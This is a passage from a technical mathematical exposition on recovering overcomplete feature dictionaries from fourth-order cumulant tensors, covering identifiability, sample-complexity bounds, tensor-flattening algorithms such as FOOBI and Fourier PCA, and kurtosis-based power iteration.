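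Cumulants of other orders may help. Non-negative coefficients, like those in the toy networks, generally have nonzero cumulants of odd order too. For three directions 120° apart, the sum of the cubed cosines is (3/4)cos 3θ, so the third cumulant determines the orientation of the triangle. For the pentagon, the same sum is zero at every angle, so the first cumulant that can determine its orientation is the fifth, or the tenth if the coefficients are symmetric about zero.

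A network could also store many pentagons, each in its own plane, with all the planes perpendicular to one another. It would have 2.5 features per dimension, or 25 in ten dimensions, well below the generic limit of 71. But each pentagon could still rotate within its plane without changing T.

### Spherical designs

Higher dimensions have their own versions of equal spacing. A spherical 4-design is a finite set of points on the unit sphere over which every polynomial of degree up to 4 has the same average as it has over the whole sphere. If the feature directions and their mirror images form a 4-design and all the weights equal λ, the contraction is

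T(u, u, u, u) = 3mλ/(d(d + 2))

for every unit vector u. The tensor stays the same under any rotation of the dictionary.

In three dimensions, the six lines through opposite corners of a regular icosahedron have this property. Unit vectors along any two of them have an inner product of ±1/√5, so the contraction along a feature is λ(1 + 5/25) = 1.2λ, the same as in every other direction. The corresponding polynomial is (x² + y² + z²)². Reznick showed that a sum of six fourth powers with real coefficients equals this polynomial only if the six directions come from a regular icosahedron, and Flavi (2024) extends the result to complex numbers in *Decompositions of powers of quadrics*. The tensor therefore determines the dictionary's shape but gives no information about its orientation.

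Generic uniqueness in three dimensions requires fewer than five features, so six are too many for the theorem to apply. From seven dimensions on, designs can be exceptions to the theorem. One example is a set of 28 directions in seven dimensions whose pairwise inner products are all ±1/3. The contraction along a feature is λ(1 + 27/81) = 4λ/3, which equals 3 × 28λ/(7 × 9), the constant value a design gives in every direction. These 28 features are not identifiable, although 28 randomly placed features would be, because generic uniqueness in seven dimensions holds for up to 29 features.

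A constant contraction needs at least d(d + 1)/2 features. With fewer, the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ don't span the space of symmetric matrices, so some nonzero symmetric matrix M is perpendicular to all of them. Contracting T with M on its first two indices and again on its last two then gives Σ λᵢ(aᵢᵀMaᵢ)² = 0. But if T has a constant positive contraction, the result is proportional to (trace M)² + 2 trace(M²), which is positive. Flavi shows that exactly d(d + 1)/2 terms are enough in 3, 7 and 23 dimensions, and that most other dimensions need one more if complex directions are allowed.

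| Dimensions d | Largest m with generic uniqueness | Fewest features that could make the contraction constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 29 | 28 |
| 10 | 71 | at least 55 |
| 23 | 649 | 276 |
| 1,000 | about 42 million | at least 500,500 |

The fourth cumulant therefore determines at least part of the orientation of any dictionary with fewer than half a million features in a thousand dimensions. It may not determine all of it, as the perpendicular pentagons show.

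### A determined answer that takes millions of samples

For equally spaced lines, the full distribution may determine the orientation even though T does not. Xiao and colleagues calculated how many samples it takes to use that information.

In their family of equally spaced dictionaries, the coefficients are independent and share a known distribution. The number of sources, the spacing and the column lengths are also known. The only unknown is the angle of the whole arrangement, and rotating it by one spacing gives the same set of lines. The main example has ten sources, so the lines are 18° apart. The density of each coefficient s is the normal density multiplied by (s² − 3)²/6, which has variance 1 and excess kurtosis 4. The projection of the data onto any unit vector has excess kurtosis 3 × 4/(2 × 10) = 0.6.

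Xiao and colleagues require an estimate to be within 4.5° of the true angle, a quarter of the spacing, with probability at least 3/4 whatever that angle is. They prove a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs to achieve this, which is about 60.3 million for ten sources.

The bound comes from comparing two arrangements 9° apart, half the spacing between neighboring directions. An estimator that meets the target could tell them apart, so the sample must be large enough to distinguish the distributions they produce. Xiao and colleagues measure the difference between these distributions with the squared Hellinger distance H², the integral of the squared difference between the square roots of the two densities. The required sample size is at least 1/(4H²), and for ten sources H² is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.

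The densities are so similar because symmetry cancels almost all variation with angle. At each radius, only a faint wave that repeats 20 times around the circle remains, along with a finer one that a 9° rotation leaves unchanged. Cumulants of every order below 20 are the same at all rotations, so an algorithm would have to use averages of products of 20 coordinates to find the orientation from cumulants.

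Xiao and colleagues also construct an estimator that needs at most 64/H² samples, or about 15 billion for ten sources. It measures the position of the wave, giving each observation a weight that depends on its distance from the origin. Without these weights, observations at different distances can cancel, because the crests at one radius may line up with the troughs at another. In simulations with three, four and five sources, the weighted estimator succeeded in 75–78% of trials with about 0.5/H² samples, and the unweighted version in 48–65%. Guessing would succeed half the time. If the same held for ten sources, about 120 million samples would be enough, which is much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.

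The sample size grows exponentially with the number of sources. For this distribution, each additional source eventually multiplies the sample size by between about 4.6 and 10.7. The exact rate is unknown, but numerical fits for up to 56 sources are close to 10.7. Part of the growth occurs because the permitted error shrinks along with the spacing.

### Why the planar examples do not settle the high-dimensional case

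The result depends on exact symmetry. Xiao and colleagues show that if known departures from equal spacing make the covariance vary with direction, one can estimate the angle from the covariance. The number of samples needed then grows only with the inverse square of the desired accuracy, multiplied by a factor that becomes large as the spacing approaches equality. Their lower bound still applies to any guarantee that covers the equally spaced case, but it does not imply that typical arrangements are as hard.

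It also depends on the smooth distribution of the coefficients. Suppose instead that ten features in the plane are each active with probability 0.01 and there is no noise. About one activation in eleven has exactly one active feature and so lies on that feature's line. A plot of a few hundred activations would show the ten lines, although T would be just as uninformative as before. The paper's more general bound does not cover such features, because it requires the average of exp(its) to fall quickly towards zero as t grows, which cannot happen when the coefficient s is exactly zero most of the time.

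Recovery can be difficult even without symmetry. *The More, the Merrier* (Anderson, Belkin and colleagues, 2013) proves a lower bound for random directions in a fixed, low dimension d. With high probability, a large set of N random unit vectors contains two disjoint subsets that can serve as dictionaries for two almost indistinguishable models. Both models have independent scaled Poisson coefficients and Gaussian noise, with strengths chosen to make the models similar. According to Xiao and colleagues, the difference between the two distributions is exponentially small in (√N/log √N)^(1/d), up to constants.

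The argument starts from mixtures of Gaussians, distributions in which each observation is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise. When many centres are packed into a small space, the noise blurs them, and two disjoint sets of centres can produce nearly the same density. Anderson and colleagues add up a Poisson-distributed number of observations from such a mixture. The counts of each centre in the sum are independent Poisson variables, so the centres serve as feature directions and the counts as coefficients.

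The exponent 1/d makes the bound very weak in high dimensions, where random directions are rarely close together. With a million random directions, (√N/log √N)^(1/d) is about 12 in two dimensions but only 1.005 in a thousand.

The tensor also distinguishes feature directions from others better in high dimensions. For 10,000 random features of equal weight λ in a thousand dimensions, its contraction averages 0.03λ over all directions but is about 1.03λ along a feature. For ten equally spaced lines in the plane, both values are 3.75λ.

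Anderson and colleagues also prove a positive result for high dimensions. They start from any d(d − 1)/2 vectors and add a small independent Gaussian perturbation to every entry. With probability approaching one as d grows, the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ of the perturbed vectors are linearly independent by a margin that shrinks only polynomially in d. Given this margin and suitable bounds on the moments of the coefficients, a known ICA algorithm recovers the directions with sample size and running time polynomial in d.

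## Recovery by flattening the tensor into a matrix

Even when the fourth cumulant tensor T determines the feature directions, we still need an algorithm to find them. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, point out that computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist for every dictionary. But for typical dictionaries with up to roughly d² features, linear algebra is enough. We rearrange T into a matrix and compute its column space, which is the span of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ. We then look for the rank-one matrices in that span.

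### The column space of the flattened tensor

Flattening groups the four indices of T into two pairs. The entry T_αβγδ goes into row (α, β) and column (γ, δ) of a matrix M with d² rows and d² columns. Write bᵢ for the d² entries of aᵢaᵢᵀ arranged as one long vector. The flattened version of aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ is then bᵢbᵢᵀ, so

M = λ₁b₁b₁ᵀ + … + λₘbₘbₘᵀ.

M has the same form as a covariance matrix, but in d² dimensions instead of d. If the vectors bᵢ are linearly independent and no weight is zero, the column space of M is their span, and the rank of M is the number of features.

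The matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ are symmetric, and a symmetric d×d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so at most that many of them can be independent. The limit is 55 in ten dimensions and 500,500 in a thousand. Janzamin and colleagues note that directions in general position give independent matrices up to this limit. Beyond it, the rank of M is smaller than the number of features. If the aᵢaᵢᵀ span all symmetric matrices, the column space contains bbᵀ for every direction b, so we can't use it to distinguish the features from other directions. This happens with the regular pentagon, whose five matrices span the three-dimensional space of symmetric 2×2 matrices.

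Even with independent matrices, the eigenvectors of M are usually not the vectors bᵢ. Eigenvectors for different eigenvalues are perpendicular, but the inner product of bᵢ and bⱼ is ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩², which is zero only when the features are perpendicular. As with covariance, we know the subspace but not the basis. Here, though, rank helps us identify the bᵢ, because each one can be reshaped into a rank-one matrix and most other vectors in the subspace cannot.

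### Four features in three dimensions

Take the four tetrahedral directions from earlier, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3, with equal weights λ. Each matrix aᵢaᵢᵀ has 1/3 in every diagonal position and ±1/3 elsewhere. The four matrices are independent, and their span consists of all matrices of the form

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| s | p | q |
| p | s | r |
| q | r | s |

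The 9×9 matrix M has four nonzero eigenvalues, 4λ/3 once and 8λ/9 three times. The eigenvector for 4λ/3 corresponds to the identity matrix, which has rank 3. For the other three, we can take the matrices in which only one of p, q and r is nonzero, which have rank 2. An eigendecomposition of M therefore gives the number of features but none of their directions.

A nonzero matrix has rank one exactly when all its 2×2 minors, the determinants of its 2×2 submatrices, are zero. Here that gives six equations:

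s² = p², s² = q², s² = r², sp = qr, sq = pr, sr = pq.

If s were zero, everything else would be too, so we can set s = 1. Then p, q and r are each ±1, with p = qr. The four solutions for (p, q, r) are (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1), which are the four features in order.

If a fifth feature is added along (1, 0, 0), the five matrices are still independent and M has rank 5, below the limit of 6. But the span now contains every symmetric matrix whose second and third diagonal entries are equal, including bbᵀ for every b of the form (x, y, y) or (x, y, −y). The last step therefore has infinitely many solutions, so independence is not enough to recover the features.

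For generic directions, the span contains no unwanted rank-one matrices when m ≤ d(d − 1)/2, or when d = 3 and m = 4. Wang and Seigal found the same limit of d(d − 1)/2 for identifying a single Gaussian feature. Seven generic features in four dimensions exceed this limit by one, and their span contains an eighth rank-one matrix. We can still recognise the extra direction, because it gets a weight of zero when we fit T as a weighted sum of all eight terms.

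### How FOOBI solves the equations

Solving systems of quadratic equations is hard in general, and finding a rank-one matrix in an arbitrary subspace is NP-hard. Cardoso published an early method for this kind of problem in 1991. In 2007, De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso introduced FOOBI (fourth-order-only blind identification), which turns the quadratic equations into linear ones. Janzamin and colleagues describe the steps.

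FOOBI computes a basis of the column space of M with a singular value decomposition and writes the unknown rank-one matrix as a combination of the basis matrices with coordinates x₁, …, xₘ. Each minor is quadratic in these coordinates. FOOBI replaces each product xᵢxⱼ with a separate unknown Xᵢⱼ, which makes every equation linear.

In the tetrahedral example the coordinates are (s, p, q, r). They have ten different products, and six equations leave a four-dimensional space of solutions, which are the matrices

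| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | u | v | w |
| u | t | w | v |
| v | w | t | u |
| w | v | u | t |

Almost every matrix of this form has the eigenvectors (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). These are the coordinates of the four features, so an ordinary eigendecomposition now finds them.

In general, the features' coordinate vectors are not perpendicular, so one solution is not enough to recover them. But the m vectors are linearly independent in m dimensions, so this part of the problem is no longer overcomplete. If Q has these vectors as its columns, every solution has the form QDQᵀ with D diagonal. For two random solutions X and Y, the eigenvectors of XY⁻¹ are the columns of Q, a method called simultaneous diagonalization. The original FOOBI algorithm diagonalizes all the solutions together, which is numerically more stable. Converting each recovered vector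 back into a d×d matrix and taking its top singular vector gives aᵢ.

### How many features FOOBI can recover

The linear equations might have other solutions, because FOOBI doesn't require the Xᵢⱼ to be products. A matrix in the span has the form c₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + cₘaₘaₘᵀ. Its minors contain no terms in cᵢ², because each aᵢaᵢᵀ has rank one, so the list of all its minors is a sum of terms cᵢcⱼDᵢⱼ over pairs of different features, where the vector Dᵢⱼ depends only on aᵢ and aⱼ. If the vectors Dᵢⱼ are linearly independent, the minors are all zero only when every product cᵢcⱼ with i ≠ j is zero. Only one coefficient can then be nonzero, so the matrix is a multiple of a single aᵢaᵢᵀ. The same argument rules out the unwanted solutions of the linear equations.

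There are m(m − 1)/2 such vectors. A symmetric d×d matrix has about d⁴/8 different minors, but only d²(d² − 1)/12 of them are linearly independent as quadratic expressions. FOOBI therefore needs

m(m − 1)/2 ≤ d²(d² − 1)/12,

or m up to about 0.41d² when d is large. The limit is 4 features in three dimensions, 41 in ten and about 408,000 in a thousand.

As with the earlier count of tensor entries, this only shows where the method must fail. De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso had argued that FOOBI works for generic dictionaries with a number of features of order d². Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Computing linear sections of varieties*, found a counterexample to a lemma on which that argument depended. The algorithm itself was sound, and they gave a different proof of its guarantee. For generic four-index tensors without symmetry, it covers m ≤ (d − 1)²/4. For the symmetric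 tensors considered here, their general theorem gives

m ≤ d(d − 1)/6,

which is 15 features in ten dimensions and 166,500 in a thousand. This leaves a range in which FOOBI passes the count but the theorem gives no guarantee.

Their version of the algorithm either reports failure or returns a decomposition with a proof that it is the only one of minimum rank. We can therefore check a particular answer without assuming that the dictionary is generic, at least if we know the tensor exactly.

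### Using a second tensor instead of minors

*Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* (Goyal, Vempala and Xiao, 2013) avoids the search for rank-one matrices by using a second tensor with the same directions and different weights. The two flattened tensors are BΛBᵀ and BΛ′Bᵀ, where B has columns b₁, …, bₘ, and Λ and Λ′ are diagonal matrices of weights. Multiplying the second by the pseudoinverse of the first gives BΛ′Λ⁻¹B⁺, where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B. If the ratio of the two weights is different for every feature, the eigenvectors of this product that have nonzero eigenvalues are the vectors bᵢ.

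The two tensors contain fourth derivatives of log E[exp(i⟨t, x⟩)], the logarithm of the Fourier transform of the activations. At t = 0, these derivatives are the entries of T. Goyal and colleagues evaluate them at random nonzero points t, where the directions are the same but the weights depend on t. Gaussian noise with unknown covariance still drops out, as it does from T.

The weight of a feature changes with t only if its coefficient has a nonzero cumulant of some order above four. Every non-Gaussian coefficient has one, by the classical theorem mentioned earlier. Fourier PCA therefore uses more information than T contains, and it can recover up to d(d + 1)/2 features if their matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ are linearly independent. In the plane, it can recover the three directions 120° apart, even though T does not determine their orientation. The pentagon's five matrices are linearly dependent, so the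 method would need eighth derivatives instead of fourth.

Goyal and colleagues proved that the number of samples and the running time are polynomial, which they describe as the first such guarantee for overcomplete ICA. The polynomial can be large, however, because it includes the number of features raised to the power k, where every coefficient must have a sufficiently large cumulant of some order above 4 and at most k. For symmetric coefficients, k is at least 6.

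### Searching the span by optimization

Another option is to measure how close uuᵀ is to the span of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ for each unit vector u. The projection of uuᵀ onto this span has length 1 if uuᵀ lies in the span and is shorter otherwise. In the tetrahedral example, its squared length is 4/3 − (u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ + u₃⁴), which is 1 at the four features and 1/3 on the coordinate axes.

The subspace power method of Kileel and Pereira starts from a random u and updates it repeatedly to increase this length. If the length reaches 1, we can subtract the corresponding term from M and search for the next feature. If it stops below 1, u is not a feature and we have to restart the search. Wang and Seigal used this method to decompose T in the experiments on image patches described earlier. Each update takes on the order of md² operations, and we don't need to form the products xᵢxⱼ.

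*Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019) turns the search into a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices without negative eigenvalues. The method chooses a random matrix G, then looks for the matrix in the span that has the largest inner product with G, subject to having trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues. The matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ are extreme points of the set of allowed matrices, so an optimum may be one of them. Different choices of G can lead to different features.

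The set can have other extreme points. For the tetrahedral features, the set looks like a tetrahedron with bulging faces. Its four corners are the features, but each point on the curved part of a face is also an extreme point. If every entry of G is −1, the optimum has 1/3 on the diagonal and −1/6 elsewhere. This matrix has rank 2 and does not correspond to any feature.

Podosinnikova and colleagues tested how often this problem occurs by solving the program for random directions, with d from 10 to 50 and m up to 1,000. They ran 50 trials for each combination of d and m and gave the program the exact span. Every trial succeeded when m was below about d²/4, and they conjecture that this is the true threshold. They proved only that, for random directions and m < (2 − ε)d log d with any fixed ε > 0, the program recovers a feature with probability approaching one as d grows. For d = 1,000, this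 bound is just under 14,000, while d²/4 is 250,000.

Their method estimates the span from the second derivatives of log E[exp⟨t, x⟩] at many random points t, so this step also avoids fourth-order statistics. At t = 0 these derivatives form the covariance matrix, which is a weighted sum of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ, and at other points the weights are different. With enough points, the sums span the whole subspace. The model has no Gaussian noise. Such noise would add its covariance to every sum, but subtracting one sum from another would remove it.

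In ten dimensions with the exact span, the semidefinite search matched or outperformed FOOBI up to m = d²/4 = 25, and its accuracy started to decline around there. On finite samples, with 30 uniformly distributed coefficients in 15 dimensions and up to 210,000 observations, the semidefinite search was slightly more accurate than FOOBI, and Fourier PCA had larger errors. Uniform coefficients are neither sparse nor heavy-tailed, so this ranking may not hold for sparse features.

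### Smoothed analysis

An algorithm that works on the exact tensor may fail on an estimate of it. How much the errors grow depends partly on σ, the smallest singular value of B. For two features at an angle θ, σ equals sin θ, so it is about 0.14 when their inner product is 0.99. When σ is small, a small error in M can greatly change the estimated span.

Some dictionaries have σ close to zero. Smoothed analysis involves adding a little random noise to arbitrary directions, as Anderson and colleagues did in the result described earlier, and determining whether an algorithm then succeeds with high probability. Bhaskara, Charikar, Moitra and Vijayaraghavan showed in 2014 that after adding such noise, σ is very likely to be at least polynomial in the size of the noise and in 1/d.

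They used this to decompose tensors with five indices and up to d²/2 features. Contracting the fifth index with two different random vectors gives two matrices with the same bᵢ but different weights. Simultaneous diagonalization then recovers the features. For activations, this requires fifth cumulants, which are zero if the coefficients are symmetrically distributed.

In *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016) proved a similar result for four indices and m ≤ d²/10, using a variant of FOOBI. The relative error in each direction is at most a constant times a condition number times the error in the flattened tensor, divided by σ². After a random disturbance, the condition number is polynomially bounded, except with exponentially small probability. In their theorem, T is a sum of terms with weight 1, with the weights absorbed into the lengths of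 the vectors, so the theorem applies to features with positive weights.

The condition number depends both on σ and on how close the vectors Dᵢⱼ, built from pairs of features, are to being linearly dependent. For the coplanar directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, σ is 0.54, well above zero, but the span contains bbᵀ for every b in the plane. In two dimensions there is only one minor, so each of the three Dᵢⱼ is a single number and they can't be independent. Tilting the directions slightly out of the plane makes the Dᵢⱼ independent, but the smaller the tilt, the closer they are to being dependent.

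Smoothed analysis therefore shows that small random perturbations usually remove these failures, although an optimiser that tends towards a special arrangement such as the pentagon may return to it after being perturbed.

### Comparing the methods

In the table, n is the number of activations and s is the number of points t in the semidefinite method, where s must be larger than m. The running times of FOOBI, Fourier PCA and the semidefinite method come from Podosinnikova and colleagues and leave out constant factors.

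| Method | Largest m | Assumption on A | Errors and noise covered | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOOBI | d(d − 1)/6 proved; the count allows about 0.41d² | Generic | Gaussian noise in the activations, but not errors in T | nd⁴ + m²d⁴ + m⁶ |
| FOOBI variant of Ma and colleagues | d²/10 | Slightly disturbed at random | Small errors in T | Polynomial |
| Fifth-order method of Bhaskara and colleagues | d²/2 | Slightly disturbed at random | Small errors in the fifth-order tensor | Polynomial |
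| Fourier PCA | d(d + 1)/2 | Independent aᵢaᵢᵀ, with σ bounded below | Sampling error and unknown Gaussian noise | nd⁴ |
| Subspace power method | d(d − 1)/2 | Generic | Gaussian noise in the activations | About md² per update, after computing the span |
| Semidefinite method | (2 − ε)d log d proved; about d²/4 in simulations | Random | None in the proof; a penalty term allows for errors in practice | nsd² |

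The largest values of m are not directly comparable, because some are proved guarantees and others are limits beyond which the method can't work. For Fourier PCA and the fifth-order method, the limit also depends on information that T does not contain.

Running time matters as much as the limit on m. In a thousand dimensions, M has 10¹² entries before we use its symmetry. With 10,000 features, the m⁶ term in FOOBI's running time is 10²⁴. If s is twice m, the semidefinite method would store about 20,000 matrices of a million entries each, which is much more manageable. Podosinnikova and colleagues ran it on 6.76 million image patches in 49 dimensions, fitting 150 features in about two hours on a laptop. They could not run FOOBI or Fourier PCA on the same problem because those methods needed too much time and memory.

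### The gap between d² and d³

The number of generic features that T determines grows like d³ and is about 42 million for d = 1000, but the algorithms above all recover at most on the order of d² features.

A higher-order tensor raises the limit. Flattening the sixth cumulant tensor gives a d³×d³ matrix whose rank can reach d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6, or about 167 million when d = 1,000. But that matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries, and sixth-order statistics are harder to estimate than fourth-order ones.

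Third-order tensors have fewer entries than fourth-order ones, but flattening them recovers far fewer terms. A direct flattening has d rows, so its rank is at most d. Kothari and colleagues instead rearrange the entries into larger matrices. In the simplest version, the matrix is 3d×3d and each single-direction term contributes rank 2, so the method can handle at most 3d/2 terms. Larger matrices raise this limit toward 2d, and their algorithm recovers up to (2 − ε)d generic terms in polynomial time for any fixed ε > 0. The result is for tensors without symmetry and assumes exact arithmetic.

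*Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) gives evidence that d² is a real barrier for four indices. Wein's model uses random directions whose entries are all ±1 before scaling. One feature's weight is 1 + δ times that of the others, and the task is to estimate its direction from T. The result applies to algorithms that compute polynomials of limited degree in the tensor entries. Such polynomials can reproduce many standard methods, including those based on eigenvectors.

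Suppose m grows like d^α. For α below 2, polynomials with degree proportional to log d recover the direction almost perfectly when also given the third-order tensor, which settles the sign. For α above 2, polynomials with degree up to some small power of d do no better than a constant guess, even when also given the corresponding tensors of orders one, two and three. Kothari and colleagues conclude that the existing fourth-order algorithms for generic directions probably can't be extended to more than order d² directions, since even random directions seem to be hard beyond that.

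The hard part is finding the directions. Even when m is far above d², a simple degree-4 polynomial can distinguish T from a random Gaussian tensor with the same mean and covariance. It may therefore be easy to detect that the activations contain this kind of structure even when no known algorithm can recover the features.

Wein's theorem does not rule out every fast algorithm. If δ is 0.1, each entry of the unscaled tensor is a whole number plus or minus 0.1, and the fractional parts immediately reveal the special direction. A small amount of noise in each entry prevents this, so Wein treats the theorem as evidence of hardness only when there is noise. The theorem suggests that the problem is hard when the weights can vary between 1 and 1 + δ, which is closer to what we would expect of real features, but it does not cover the standard problem in which all the weights are equal.

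The theorem is also asymptotic, and its constants are large. For polynomials of degree D, the explicit lower bound applies when m is at least 4,864D⁸d². Even at D = 1, this is almost 5 billion features in a thousand dimensions, far more than the 42 million that T can determine. The bound covers part of the gap between d² and d³ only when d is above about 117,000. In a thousand dimensions, the case for a barrier rests on the general pattern and the lack of a better algorithm.

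Finally, the bound applies to algorithms that take T and the lower-order tensors as input. An algorithm that works on the activations can use higher cumulants, as Fourier PCA does, or the fact that most coefficients are exactly zero.

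## Searching for directions of high kurtosis

Flattening recovers the features using a matrix with d⁴ entries. An approach that uses fewer resources is to search for a local maximum of T(u, u, u, u) over unit vectors u. For whitened activations, T(u, u, u, u) is the excess kurtosis of the projection ⟨x, u⟩. Each search gives one candidate feature, and new starting points may give others. This recovers the dictionary only if every feature corresponds to a local maximum and the searches reach those maxima rather than spurious ones.

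### Power iteration and the FastICA step

The gradient of T(u, u, u, u) is four times the vector

T(·, u, u, u) = Σ λᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩³aᵢ.

Tensor power iteration replaces u with this vector, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Cubing makes the largest inner products dominate. With two perpendicular features of equal weight, each step cubes the tangent of the angle between u and the nearer one. If u starts 30° from that feature, it is 10.9° away after one step, 0.4° after two, and less than 0.0001° after three.

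We can compute the step without building T. For centred activations with covariance matrix C,

T(·, u, u, u) = E[⟨x, u⟩³x] − 3V(u)Cu.

Estimating the first average takes one pass through the data, with about 2d multiplications per activation, whereas T itself has 28 trillion entries when d = 2304. After whitening, C is the identity and V(u) is 1, so the step becomes E[⟨x, u⟩³x] − 3u.

This is also a step of FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm. As Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, describe it, FastICA chooses a function G that measures non-Gaussianity and replaces u with

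E[G′(⟨x, u⟩)x] − E[G″(⟨x, u⟩)]u,

rescaled to length 1. If G(s) = s⁴/4, then G′(s) = s³ and G″(s) = 3s². The second average is 3 for whitened data, which gives the power iteration step exactly. *Tensor Methods in High Dimensional Data Analysis* (2024) makes the same identification and traces the cumulant version of FastICA to a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen. For functions G that grow more slowly, the step is no longer a contraction of T alone.

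### Finding the next feature

After finding one direction, FastICA can search for another by removing from u, at every step, its component along the directions already found. This loses nothing when the features are perpendicular, but it excludes any feature that overlaps with those directions. In the example of four tetrahedral features in three dimensions, the first search can find a₁ exactly. The second search is then restricted to the plane perpendicular to a₁, which contains none of the other three features. The contraction equals 8λ/9 in every direction in that plane, so the search has no slope to follow.

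Another option, deflation, subtracts the first feature's term from T and searches the remainder. With perpendicular features, each peak lies exactly on a feature and its height is the feature's weight, so the subtraction leaves only the other terms. When features overlap, the peaks change in position and height. At u = a₁, the power step returns λ₁a₁ plus a contribution from every feature that overlaps with a₁, so it moves u away from a₁.

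*Landscape analysis of an improved power method for tensor decomposition* (Kileel, Klock and Pereira, 2021) illustrates this with two features of equal weight in the plane. The peaks shift towards each other as the angle between the features shrinks, and merge at 60°. By direct calculation, each peak is 0.3° from its feature when the features are 80° apart, and 8° when they are 65° apart. If we subtract a term at one of the peaks in the 65° case, with the peak's height as the weight, the next peak is almost 4° from the other feature.

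This merging also explains why, in the earlier example of two perpendicular features with strong Gaussian noise between them, excess kurtosis was highest away from both features. Whitening compresses the noisy direction and leaves the lines through the features only 34° apart, so the two features share one peak in excess kurtosis. The version of the step that uses C avoids this because it increases the fourth cumulant without whitening.

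For many random directions in high dimensions, the shifts are much smaller. When the weights are equal, the contributions of the other features add up to a shift of roughly √(15m/d³) radians. For d = 2304, that is about 0.0045 with 16,384 features and 0.036, or 2°, with 1,048,576. Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, remark that one can subtract each component after finding it and search again. This is reasonable with shifts this small, although the errors accumulate over thousands of subtractions.

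Restarting from a new random point avoids the accumulation, but many runs find features that earlier runs already found. If every run were equally likely to end at each feature, finding all m would take about m(ln m + 0.58) runs on average, or 168,000 for 16,384 features. In experiments with d = 64, Qu and colleagues recovered whole dictionaries using on the order of m log m runs.

### How far features stand out

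With more features, each one stands out less from the background. Suppose the directions are random, the coefficients are independent and Bernoulli-Gaussian with σ = 1, all features are active with the same small probability p, and there is no noise. Each feature then has variance p and weight close to 3p.

For two random unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared inner product averages 1/d and the fourth power averages about 3/d². If u lies along a feature, that feature contributes 1 to each sum and the others contribute the averages, so

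T(u, u, u, u) ≈ 3p(1 + 3m/d²) and V(u) ≈ p(1 + m/d).

Dividing the first by the square of the second gives an excess kurtosis of about

(3/p)(1 + 3m/d²)/(1 + m/d)².

If u is a random direction, only the averages remain. The fourth cumulant is about 9pm/d² and the variance is pm/d, so the excess kurtosis is about 9/(pm), or 9/k. The contrast, meaning the ratio of the two kurtoses, is

(m/3)(1 + 3m/d²)/(1 + m/d)²,

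which is close to 1 + d²/(3m) when m is much larger than d. It does not depend on p.

The table evaluates the formulas for d = 2304, with k = 100 features active on average.

| Number of features m | Excess kurtosis along a feature | Along a random direction | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 7.5 | 0.09 | 84 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| 5,308,416 (= d²) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.3 |

The short formula gives 109 instead of 84 in the first row because m is only seven times d there, so a feature's own variance noticeably raises the variance along its direction. The two formulas agree in the second row. Features therefore become harder to distinguish from the background as m approaches d². According to *Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration* (Wu and Zhou, 2022), the height is nearly the same at every point of the sphere when m is much larger than d².

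These figures are for exact averages, and noise or dependence between coefficients would change them.

### Features with small weights

The assumption of equal weights also matters. If one feature has a hundredth of the weight of the others, the height along it is only 1 + d²/(300m) times the background, which is 2.1 times for 16,384 features and 1.02 times for 1,048,576.

A weak feature may not have a peak at all. Suppose a weak feature has weight λ, a strong one has weight 1, and their inner product ρ is small and positive. At a small angle φ from the weak feature towards the strong one, the slope of the objective is proportional to (ρ + φ)³ − λφ. A peak near the weak feature requires this slope to reach zero, which happens when (ρ + φ)³/φ = λ. The smallest value of (ρ + φ)³/φ is 27ρ²/4, at φ = ρ/2, so the weak feature has a peak only if ρ is below about 0.385√λ. For λ = 0.01, the limit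 is 0.0385.

Random directions in 2304 dimensions have inner products of about 0.021 in size, and about 6% of pairs exceed the limit of 0.0385. If a thousand features each have a hundred times the weight of the weak one, about 65 of them will exceed that limit in their inner product with it. A climb that starts exactly at the weak feature would then move away towards a stronger one. A difference in activation probability between 0.01 and 0.0001 is enough to produce a weight ratio of a hundred, as calculated earlier.

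Even when a weak feature has a peak, random starts rarely reach it. With perpendicular features, power iteration converges to the feature with the largest starting value of √λᵢ|⟨aᵢ, u⟩|. A feature with a hundredth of its competitors' weight must therefore start with an inner product more than ten times as large as any of theirs, which almost never happens when there are many competitors.

We therefore have to remove the strong features first, and accurately. If the estimate of a strong feature is off by 0.0045 radians, subtracting its term leaves a residue up to 0.006 high, which is more than half the weight of the weak feature.

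### What the convergence theorems cover

Comparing the objective's values at features and at typical points does not rule out spurious local maxima elsewhere. Several theorems address this problem, each for a different kind of dictionary or starting point.

*Guaranteed Non-Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition via Alternating Rank-1 Updates* (Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin, 2014) shows that a search that starts close enough to a feature converges to a point near it. The permitted starting distance is a constant when the weights are equal and shrinks as they become more unequal. The paper assumes that the features are random unit vectors, although its proof uses fixed conditions that random vectors satisfy, mainly incoherence. For a tensor of order r, the number of features has to grow more slowly than d^(r/2), which is d² at order four.

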